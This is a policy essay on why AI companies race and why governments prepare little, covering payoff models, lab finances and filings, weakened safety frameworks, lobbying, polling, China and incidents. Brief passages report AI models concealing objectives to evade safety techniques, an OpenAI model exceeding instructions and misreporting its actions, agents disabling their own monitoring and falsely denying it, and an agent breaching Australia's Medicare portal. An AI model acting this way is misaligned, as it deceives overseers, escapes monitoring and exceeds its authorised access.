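Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are each deciding whether to spend a year improving their safeguards before training a larger model. The figures are illustrative and in billions of dollars. If both train immediately, they share the customers and earn 20 each, but each has an expected loss of 8 from accidents, which leaves 12. If both wait, they earn 18 each because some sales come later, and the expected loss falls to 2, which leaves 16. If only Alder trains immediately, it takes most of the customers and earns 30 while Birch earns 6. Accidents from Alder's rushed model give each company an expected loss of 5, so Alder ends up with 25 and Birch with 1.

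| | Birch slows down | Birch goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder slows down** | Alder 16, Birch 16 | Alder 1, Birch 25 |
| **Alder goes on** | Alder 25, Birch 1 | Alder 12, Birch 12 |

Alder earns more by continuing, whether or not Birch slows down. It earns 25 instead of 16 if Birch slows down, and 12 instead of 1 if Birch doesn't. Birch reasons in the same way, so both continue and earn 12, though each would have earned 16 if both had slowed down. Trust would not help them, because Alder would earn more by continuing even if it were certain that Birch would slow down.

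A rule that binds both companies can change this. Suppose a regulator fines any company that does not slow down. The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If it is above 9, a company does better to slow down when its rival does. If it is above 11, the company does better to slow down whatever its rival does. A fine of 20 is large enough if the chance of detection is 60%, which makes the expected fine 12, but not if the chance is 30%, which makes it 6.

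On these figures, the fines in existing laws are much too small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 11,000 times too low. The EU's maximum, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be about $2 billion for a company of Anthropic's present size. Companies also obey laws for other reasons, such as reputation, and the European Commission can restrict a model's sale as well as impose fines. But to change Alder's decision, a legislature would probably need the power to stop a model.

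Alder and Birch might manage without a regulator if they expect to face the same choice with every new model. Each could promise to slow down for as long as the other does, and to race for good if the other cheats. A company that cheats gains 9 once (25 − 16) and loses 4 in every later round (16 − 12). Each company therefore has reason to keep the promise only if it thinks there is at least a 69% chance (9 ÷ 13) of another round. A company that expects an intelligence explosion to settle the race within a model or two has little reason to keep it. Rivals who agree to hold back a product may also break competition law, so real companies would probably need a government's permission.

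### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known mathematical model of the race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

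A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after any disaster. The number *e* measures enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team was going to win anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.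 With five such teams it is 80%. If the two teams have half as much enmity, both choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when the two hostile teams can see each other's capability. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader knows how close its rival is and cuts safety just far enough to stay ahead. This complicates the case for companies being more open, though the result concerns only openness about capability. Openness about safeguards could have the opposite effect.

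The model assumes that each team chooses once, that only the winner can cause a disaster and that being safer always slows a team down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally. Real companies release many AI systems, several companies could cause harm, and a careful one might attract more customers. So the model is a better guide to what makes a race worse, such as extra rivals or hostility, than to how likely a disaster is.

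Economists usually expect companies to wait for better information before investing, especially when they could lose a lot. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why this doesn't hold when the company that finishes first gains a large advantage, since a company that waits risks coming second.

### The money at stake

Anthropic has disclosed its accounts because it plans to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from its updated filing that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million, mainly because computing power bought at short notice is expensive. The company has committed to about $895 billion of spending, most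 of it on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 times its yearly revenue at the third quarter's rate.

Anthropic therefore has to keep growing, and it says that new models drive its growth. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company's statement that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which suggests that its rivals are close. In September it released a new model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of pacing frontier AI development.

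But Anthropic could afford a pause. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay its operating expenses for two years without any revenue. Its spending commitments would shorten that. A six-month halt to training would still not bankrupt Anthropic, but the company would lose its place among the leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, the step Christiano fears most, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

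Anthropic's ordinary shareholders will have little power to forbid a pause. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose, here the development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the directors, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. If pressure from shareholders were the main obstacle, Anthropic should be unusually free to slow down. But it says it can't do so alone, which suggests that competition is a bigger obstacle.

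OpenAI's history suggests that such structures can fail under pressure anyway. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled it dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had said he lacked candour and had not cited a dispute over the safety of a particular model. Still, the episode showed similar boards how hard it is to overrule a company whose staff and investors have billions of dollars at stake.

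### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic also warned prospective investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. The company added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) found that 93 of the filing's 335 pages dealt with risks. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks in its own filing.

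Companies have to list the risks to their business, and lawyers like long lists because a shareholder who was warned has a weaker case. The length of Anthropic's list is therefore poor evidence of how worried anyone there is. Mowshowitz thinks the company played the danger down, since it mentions extinction only briefly and treats misbehaving models mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

The filing is better evidence about priorities. Anthropic said the returns on its safety work were unclear, and that safety, computing power and expensive staff compete for limited funds. It did not disclose its spending on safety, but it had said that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for research went to safety. Some safety work needs little computing power, so safety's share of staff time may be higher.

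### How the promises changed

A company's safety framework is the main place where it promises to put safety ahead of sales. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and undertook to stop developing a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace how the promise weakened:

- **September 2023.** Anthropic might loosen its own rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help to prevent.
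- **October 2024.** It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then press the US government to regulate.
- **February 2026.** It dropped the promise to pause. It moved the stronger safeguards, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

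Anthropic explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. This is Birch's position in the table. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

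Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, when it decided that its new security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released its first model under that standard. It argued that the dangers at that level came from large numbers of users getting around safeguards, and seldom from theft. That is plausible, but a standard constrains a company little if the company can loosen it just before having to meet it.

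Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its promises, but accepts that it was responsible for giving people a different impression. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force an expensive pause. They have come to prefer an honest, weaker promise to a strong one that the company would not have kept. They welcome the new public risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, but write that the company still largely assesses itself and that, by its own reasoning, it should be campaigning harder for regulation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new policy doesn't require anything to happen before a release.

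Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in two cases. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, but Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither case is likely, because several companies are close together at the frontier and reveal little about their safeguards.

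The policy may face a test soon. A model can count as highly capable if AI progress is running at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to speed up further. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. That is close to the threshold, though METR and Anthropic may measure progress differently.

OpenAI has a similar exception. Its *Preparedness Framework* said that the company would not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk, and that a "Critical" model would need safeguards even during development. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust these requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the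 adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

Those conditions limit the clause, but it still ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI's are at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. If OpenAI judges that the extra risk is small, it could drop to 4 and still have stronger safeguards than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and of OpenAI's decision in the same revision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation.

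Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and widened it in September 2025 to cover models that manipulate people or resist being shut down. In February 2025 it had warned that its use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. So all three companies have made at least some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals do.

### Did they keep their promises?

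In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have good security that they keep secret, so a low score shows only that outsiders can't check whether a company is keeping its commitment.

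Google is a clearer example of a company missing a promise. It had agreed in Seoul to be open about its safety tests, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, without a safety report. It published a short one weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its word. Google replied that the first release was experimental and that it was honouring its commitments.

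The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, has experts grade AI companies on safety. In December 2025 they gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI much more capable than people. These grades depend on the experts' judgment, but the ranking matches the usual view of which companies take safety most seriously.

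Anthropic told investors that it believes the market will reward safe and trustworthy AI. If so, a poor safety score should hurt a company's value. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that an outside grader cut Anthropic's score again in October 2025, and that the company then gained more than $900 billion in value. The lower score evidently did not deter many investors, though this does not prove that they dislike safety, since they were mostly pricing the company's sales.

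### Lobbying and elections

AI companies now spend much more on lobbying than they did when they signed the 2023 statement. OpenAI's reported federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $26 million that year.

The election money is larger. Leading the Future, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes separate state laws on AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour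 AI safeguards.

Companies have also fought particular bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later, it endorsed the milder Senate Bill 53. But the industry does not always get its way. Much of it wanted a ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected the ban in 2025.

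Anthropic's draft law is the most revealing case, because the company says competition stops it from acting alone. In October 2026 Politico published the text, which Anthropic had been showing privately to people in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

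In the Alder and Birch example, a company that sincerely wants both companies to slow down should ask for a rule that regulators can enforce easily. Anthropic's safety policy describes something close to that, with outside bodies deciding which developers must prove their models safe and whether the proof is good enough. Anthropic's draft bill would have made the government prove the danger instead. The company may have thought that a stronger bill could not pass, in which case proposing a weaker one would be a reasonable tactic, but it chose the weaker text before Congress had forced it to.

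### Caution that cost something

Companies sometimes give up money for safety. In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that tests had found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). No law required the cancellation, and rivals were releasing models at the time. But the defect would also have annoyed paying customers, and the cancellation set OpenAI back only by weeks, since it had a successor on sale by November.

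Anthropic has lost more by limiting military use of its models. It refused to give the US government permission to use them for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's decision in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute concerns misuse, so it is only indirect evidence of what Anthropic would do about a model that might escape control.

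At the end of November, Altman and Brockman proposed that all the leading developers accept limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would need adequate safeguards to pass each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

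Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's own figures and an offer to work together. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. A company that reached the limit could still use rewards to make its model much better at hacking or research. This is a serious flaw, because Christiano expects this part of training to teach models to seek power.

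Neither company has promised to observe any limit unilaterally. This fits the example in which Alder and Birch both want a slowdown and neither will start one. But a company that wanted credit for caution without giving anything up would take the same position. A binding agreement, or serious support for one of the stronger bills in Congress, would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Do places with less industry prepare more?

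If commercial interests are the main obstacle, governments with few AI companies to protect should have done the most.

| Place | Companies building frontier AI | Binding safety duties on them |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The most in the world | None |
| California | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Yes, after the governor vetoed a stronger bill |
| New York | Few | Yes, from January 2027 |
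| European Union | Few, mainly Mistral in France | Yes, the strictest |
| Britain | Google DeepMind | None, only tests by agreement |
| Japan | Few | None with penalties |
| Canada | Few, mainly Cohere | None; a bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| Australia | None | None |

The EU and the federal government fit the theory, but the other places mostly don't. California has more to lose than anywhere else and passed the first American law, while Japan, Canada and Australia have little to lose and have passed nothing comparable. A small country may gain nothing by acting, because a company can withhold its product there. The EU can insist on its rules because it has about 450 million consumers.

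Commercial interests seem to weaken AI laws. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models. France had the start-up Mistral to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The other member states and the European Parliament still secured obligations for the most capable models.

The incentives also explain some missing measures much better than others. They explain well why no company has halted the training of larger models, and fairly well why tests before release are not compulsory. Anthropic earns about $185 million a day. If a 30-day wait for test results reduced its sales in that period by a tenth, it would lose more than $550 million, so it has a strong reason to want tests to be quick or voluntary. Incident reports cost little to write, but they can embarrass a company and invite lawsuits.

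Emergency plans for losing control of AI threaten almost nobody's profits. Cloud companies might object to a plan that let officials disconnect their data centres, but there is no sign that any company has lobbied against such planning. Governments could write most of these plans without the companies' agreement, but no country in the table has published one.

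## Is a lack of political will what holds it back?

Emergency plans don't threaten anyone's profits, and even people who doubt the danger have little reason to oppose them. If governments still don't write them, perhaps officials have nothing to gain from doing so. Political will is the readiness of people in office to spend money and time, and to risk votes, on a goal. In a democracy it depends heavily on what voters reward, which can differ a lot from what they tell pollsters they believe.

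### What people believe

In a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) poll of 1,770 American adults in late October 2025, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an essay that collects polls on the subject, reports these results. By these figures, the public is far gloomier than the AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey, whose median estimate was 5%.

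Most of the 53% probably don't hold this belief the way they hold beliefs about prices. In the same survey, 71% were concerned about being able to afford groceries, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The question also set no date, at least as the essay reports it, so the 53% could include people who think AI will destroy humanity in 300 years and have no reason to mention it to a candidate for Congress.

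Other polls, using different questions, found similar numbers. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, though at least four other possible causes worried more people. In September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico on the risk that advanced AI would "someday" destroy humanity. Of these, 17% called it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These results can't show a trend, because one question was about worry and another about the size of a risk. Pew Research Center's polls are better for that because they have repeated one question for years. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in mid-2026, although some of them are thinking of jobs or schools rather than extinction.

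Polls also show public support for particular measures. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, in which 86% backed independent safety standards even if they slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted to carry on. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. The Future of Life Institute's poll, which found a majority for holding superintelligence back, surveyed 2,000 adults (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). A campaign group paid for that poll, but the independent polls found similar views.

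### What people vote on

AI ranks well below the economy when pollsters ask people about election issues. In October 2026, a month after the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace, the Associated Press and NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote in the coming midterms. According to EconoTimes, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war in Iran and 35% AI. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) reports a July survey that asked voters, without giving them a list, to name the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. The economy came first with 29%, and AI did not reach the 4% needed to appear in the results.

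The 35% is more than a politician might expect. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in the spring which three issues would matter most to voters, and only 6% picked AI or data centres. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the AP's respondents could choose more than three issues. Still, legislators whose staff leave AI off the list will not hear much about it.

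Voters do object to politicians' support for one thing connected with AI, local data centres. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 3,917 registered voters surveyed dislike elected officials who support building data centres in their area, while 8% like them. The objections are mostly about electricity bills, water and noise. Unlike a loss of control of AI, a data centre has a known location and a scheduled planning meeting.

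Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and reported that AI is not a polarised subject. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of adults agree with neither party on AI policy. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle it. This should make a bipartisan bill easier to pass, but neither party has much to gain from passing one.

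Broad support can lose to narrow opposition when few supporters vote on the issue. Suppose 86% of a district's 300,000 voters favour AI safety standards. If one in 200 of those supporters would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who backs the standards gains 1,290 votes. The other 14% include people whose jobs depend on AI. If one in 20 of that 14% would change their vote, the candidate loses 2,100. These switching rates are invented. The smaller group outweighs the larger one only if its members are more than about six times as likely to switch (86 ÷ 14), which is easier to imagine when jobs are at stake.

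### Why prevention earns no votes

The best evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from floods and storms. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined election results, disaster damage and federal spending for nearly all 3,141 American counties over the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, which mostly meant payments to people after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood defences, emergency training and earthquake plans. They compared each county with itself at other elections and with the rest of the country in the same year, so a county that always votes Republican or always floods doesn't distort the result.

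Counties that had received more disaster relief in the three years before an election gave more votes to the president's party. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. When Healy and Malhotra left out each election in turn, its estimated effect was slightly negative four times and about zero once, and never large enough to distinguish from chance.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. Even a president who cared only about the next four years would have had reason to spend more on it if voters had noticed the benefit. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, almost 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. Relief spending per person rose from $5 in the three years before the 1988 election to $68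 in the three years before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending per person fell from $1.41 to $0.53, excluding grants to fire departments that were mostly meant for terrorism.

They suggest several reasons. Relief arrives as a cheque to a particular household, while a levee protects everyone in the area. Television crews film rescues and ignore drainage works. A levee's benefit may come under a later president, and people can't see the flood it prevented. Voters may also just care less about the future. All of these reasons apply to AI, especially the difficulty of seeing a disaster that was prevented. The people who repaired computers before 2000 had the same problem.

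Healy and Malhotra cite research that political motives, not need, accounted for nearly half of federal disaster relief payments, so some of the link between relief and votes may run from votes to money. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor that reached a different conclusion, that voters value preparedness more than legislators assume and that legislators could win support by promising it.

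Both findings can be true, since people may like preparation when someone describes it to them and still not notice whether their president paid for it. In that case a politician might gain from talking about an emergency plan for AI but not from quietly writing one. Living with danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people support preparation, since Americans in areas prone to fires or hurricanes are no more willing than others to support spending on it.

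### The race with China

American officials who oppose a slowdown usually cite China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not. Three days later, when reporters asked President Trump whether extinction worried him, he said it didn't, and that his concern was being "put in a very bad position" if America failed to "win AI", as SmarterArticles recounts. His administration's AI plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*.

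China's leaders talk more about cooperation. Days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. That was partly a complaint about American limits on selling advanced chips to China. China is behind, so it has more to gain from sharing, and its proposal would not limit how capable Chinese companies make their models.

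The US and Chinese governments have held few official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026 both countries endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration. No agreement between them limits the training of frontier models.

The argument about China is a good one against a long halt by the United States alone. If Chinese models are four to seven months behind, as the British institute estimates for foreign models, a year's halt could give up the lead, but a halt of two or three months would not. Chinese developers might also slow down if the Americans did, because a follower gains part of its speed by copying the leader, through published research or by theft. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of its speed comes from copying.

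American policy has not always matched the argument that the country must stay ahead of China in AI. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Supporters say the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. But a government that cared above all about staying ahead would be unlikely to risk helping China catch up, so the race probably constrains officials less than winner-take-all rhetoric suggests.

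Rivalry could also be a reason to prepare. An emergency plan or a duty to report incidents would not delay an American model, and the security that Christiano wants would make it harder for a foreign government to steal the model. Rivalry with China explains the lack of a treaty much better than the lack of plans.

### Do incidents move governments?

Many people who worry about AI expect a frightening accident to change politics. Several small ones happened in 2026. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later it described two newer cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely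 denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

The Australian case did the most to get a government involved. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, but the government learned of it only in September. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia had no binding safety duties for frontier developers, and by November its ministers were planning new rules. Under a law like New York's, with its 72-hour reporting limit, they would have learned of the breach about three months sooner.

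In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, acted without waiting for Congress. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry begun over the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the agency reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* says the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

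The inquiry began before Coxon resigned, so September's alarm did not cause it. It relies on the FTC's long-standing power over unfair and deceptive practices, which suits cases where a company exaggerates its safeguards but is poorly suited to cases where a company has been honest about a model it cannot control. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists a dozen events that raised concern about a danger and rates the harm each did. To compare AI with other technologies, the table below shows some of these events, followed by the AI incidents.

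| Event | Harm | What governments did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left men with syphilis untreated (1972) | Significant, local | US law on research with human subjects | 2 years |
| Discovery of the ozone hole (1985) | Significant, regional | Montreal Protocol | 2 years |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill (1989) | Significant, local | Law requiring double hulls on oil tankers | About 17 months |
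| Cloning of Dolly the sheep (1997) | None | Helped to bring about Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops | About 2 years |
| Suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory | Significant, global | No significant change | |
| Break-ins by AI agents (2026) | Minor | Voluntary accord and subpoenas in the US, planned rules in Australia | 2 to 5 months so far |

The size of the harm does not predict the size of the response. Dolly hurt nobody and helped to change European farming, while the possibility that a laboratory accident caused COVID-19, which killed millions, has changed almost nothing. The successful cases had a person or product the public could blame and a rule legislators could write, but nobody has established what caused COVID-19.

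This list is a poor guide to how often incidents lead to action, because events that led to nothing rarely become famous examples. AI Impacts is also less sure of the cases it did not study in depth. But the laws on human experiments and oil tankers took between one and two years, so the lack of an American law five months after the break-in at Hugging Face does not yet show that the incidents won't lead to one.

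### Good reasons to hesitate

Congress is badly equipped to judge AI, so a legislator who does nothing about it isn't necessarily weak or bought. Congress closed its own scientific advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995, and most members now depend on companies, campaigners and a few overworked staff to tell them what a model can do. A rule based on a numerical threshold, such as 10^26 operations, may be out of date before the regulator has hired anyone to apply it.

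Alarm also produces bad rules. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, both on AI Impacts' list, had little to do with genetically modified crops. But amid the alarm about them, European opposition to the crops rose by more than ten percentage points in many countries between 1996 and 1999, and the restrictions that followed are still largely in place. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 did too little harm to measure. No new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades afterwards, though companies had already been cancelling plants. Coal supplied much of the electricity instead, and it kills far more people per unit of electricity.

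A rule can also delay large benefits. The one-year halt to training larger models was worth its assumed cost of $1 trillion only if the risk of catastrophe over ten years was above 3%. Suppose the halt also delayed medical advances that would have saved 100,000 American lives. At $10 million a life, the cost doubles to $2 trillion and the threshold rises to about 6%. Someone who puts the risk at 4% should then go from supporting the halt to opposing it, even though their estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

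These are sound reasons to be slow about halts, licences and detailed technical standards. They don't apply to a plan for disconnecting a data centre, which would not delay any medicine. Weak political will also partly explains the lack of expertise, since Congress could have reopened its advisory office at any time in the past 31 years but has not.

### Has action followed concern?

If political will were the main obstacle, we would expect governments to do more when the public is more alarmed. In the United States this has happened, up to a point. Biden's order and the Bletchley summit came five months after the extinction statement of 2023. SmarterArticles' essay complains that the warnings spread everywhere in September 2026 and "nothing happened". As a measure, it cites a London march that February, the largest ever held about AI safety, which drew some 300 people. But the White House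 accord came three weeks after Coxon's post, from a president who had been calling the warnings a hoax. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the same month, and three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress by December.

But alarm has mostly produced promises. Senate Republicans blocked the attempts to fast-track legislation when public attention was highest. Promises made out of fear can lapse once the fear passes, as pandemic funding did. The first deadlines in the accord fall on 31 December, when few people will be paying attention.

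The link between public concern and legislation disappears when one compares countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, the joint highest share, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Yet South Korea has a national law on the largest models and the United States doesn't. The EU adopted its rules when the public was paying much less attention than it is now. In both South Korea and the EU, officials drafted the law over several years as ordinary business, and parliaments passed it without great public pressure. So public fear isn't necessary for action, though it may be in a system like the American one, where a determined minority of senators can stop a bill.

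### Would more will be enough?

Strong political will achieves little when nobody knows what to do. The National Cancer Act of 1971 had enormous public support and plenty of money, but the American death rate from cancer kept rising for another twenty years. The ozone treaty worked faster partly because DuPont's chemists had already found candidates to replace CFCs, and the new law made it profitable to finish developing them.

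Controlling a superintelligence looks more like curing cancer did in 1971. Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning one, and Christiano thinks no current method has better than even odds of working. However determined a government was, it could not order companies to use a method that doesn't exist. It could fund research, which might fail, or forbid anyone to build a superintelligence until the research succeeds. A ban would be a partial remedy. The US government showed in June that it could take two leading models off the market within days, so it could probably stop American companies. It could not stop Chinese companies without an agreement, and compliance would be very hard to check if the agreement covered improved algorithms as well as large data centres.

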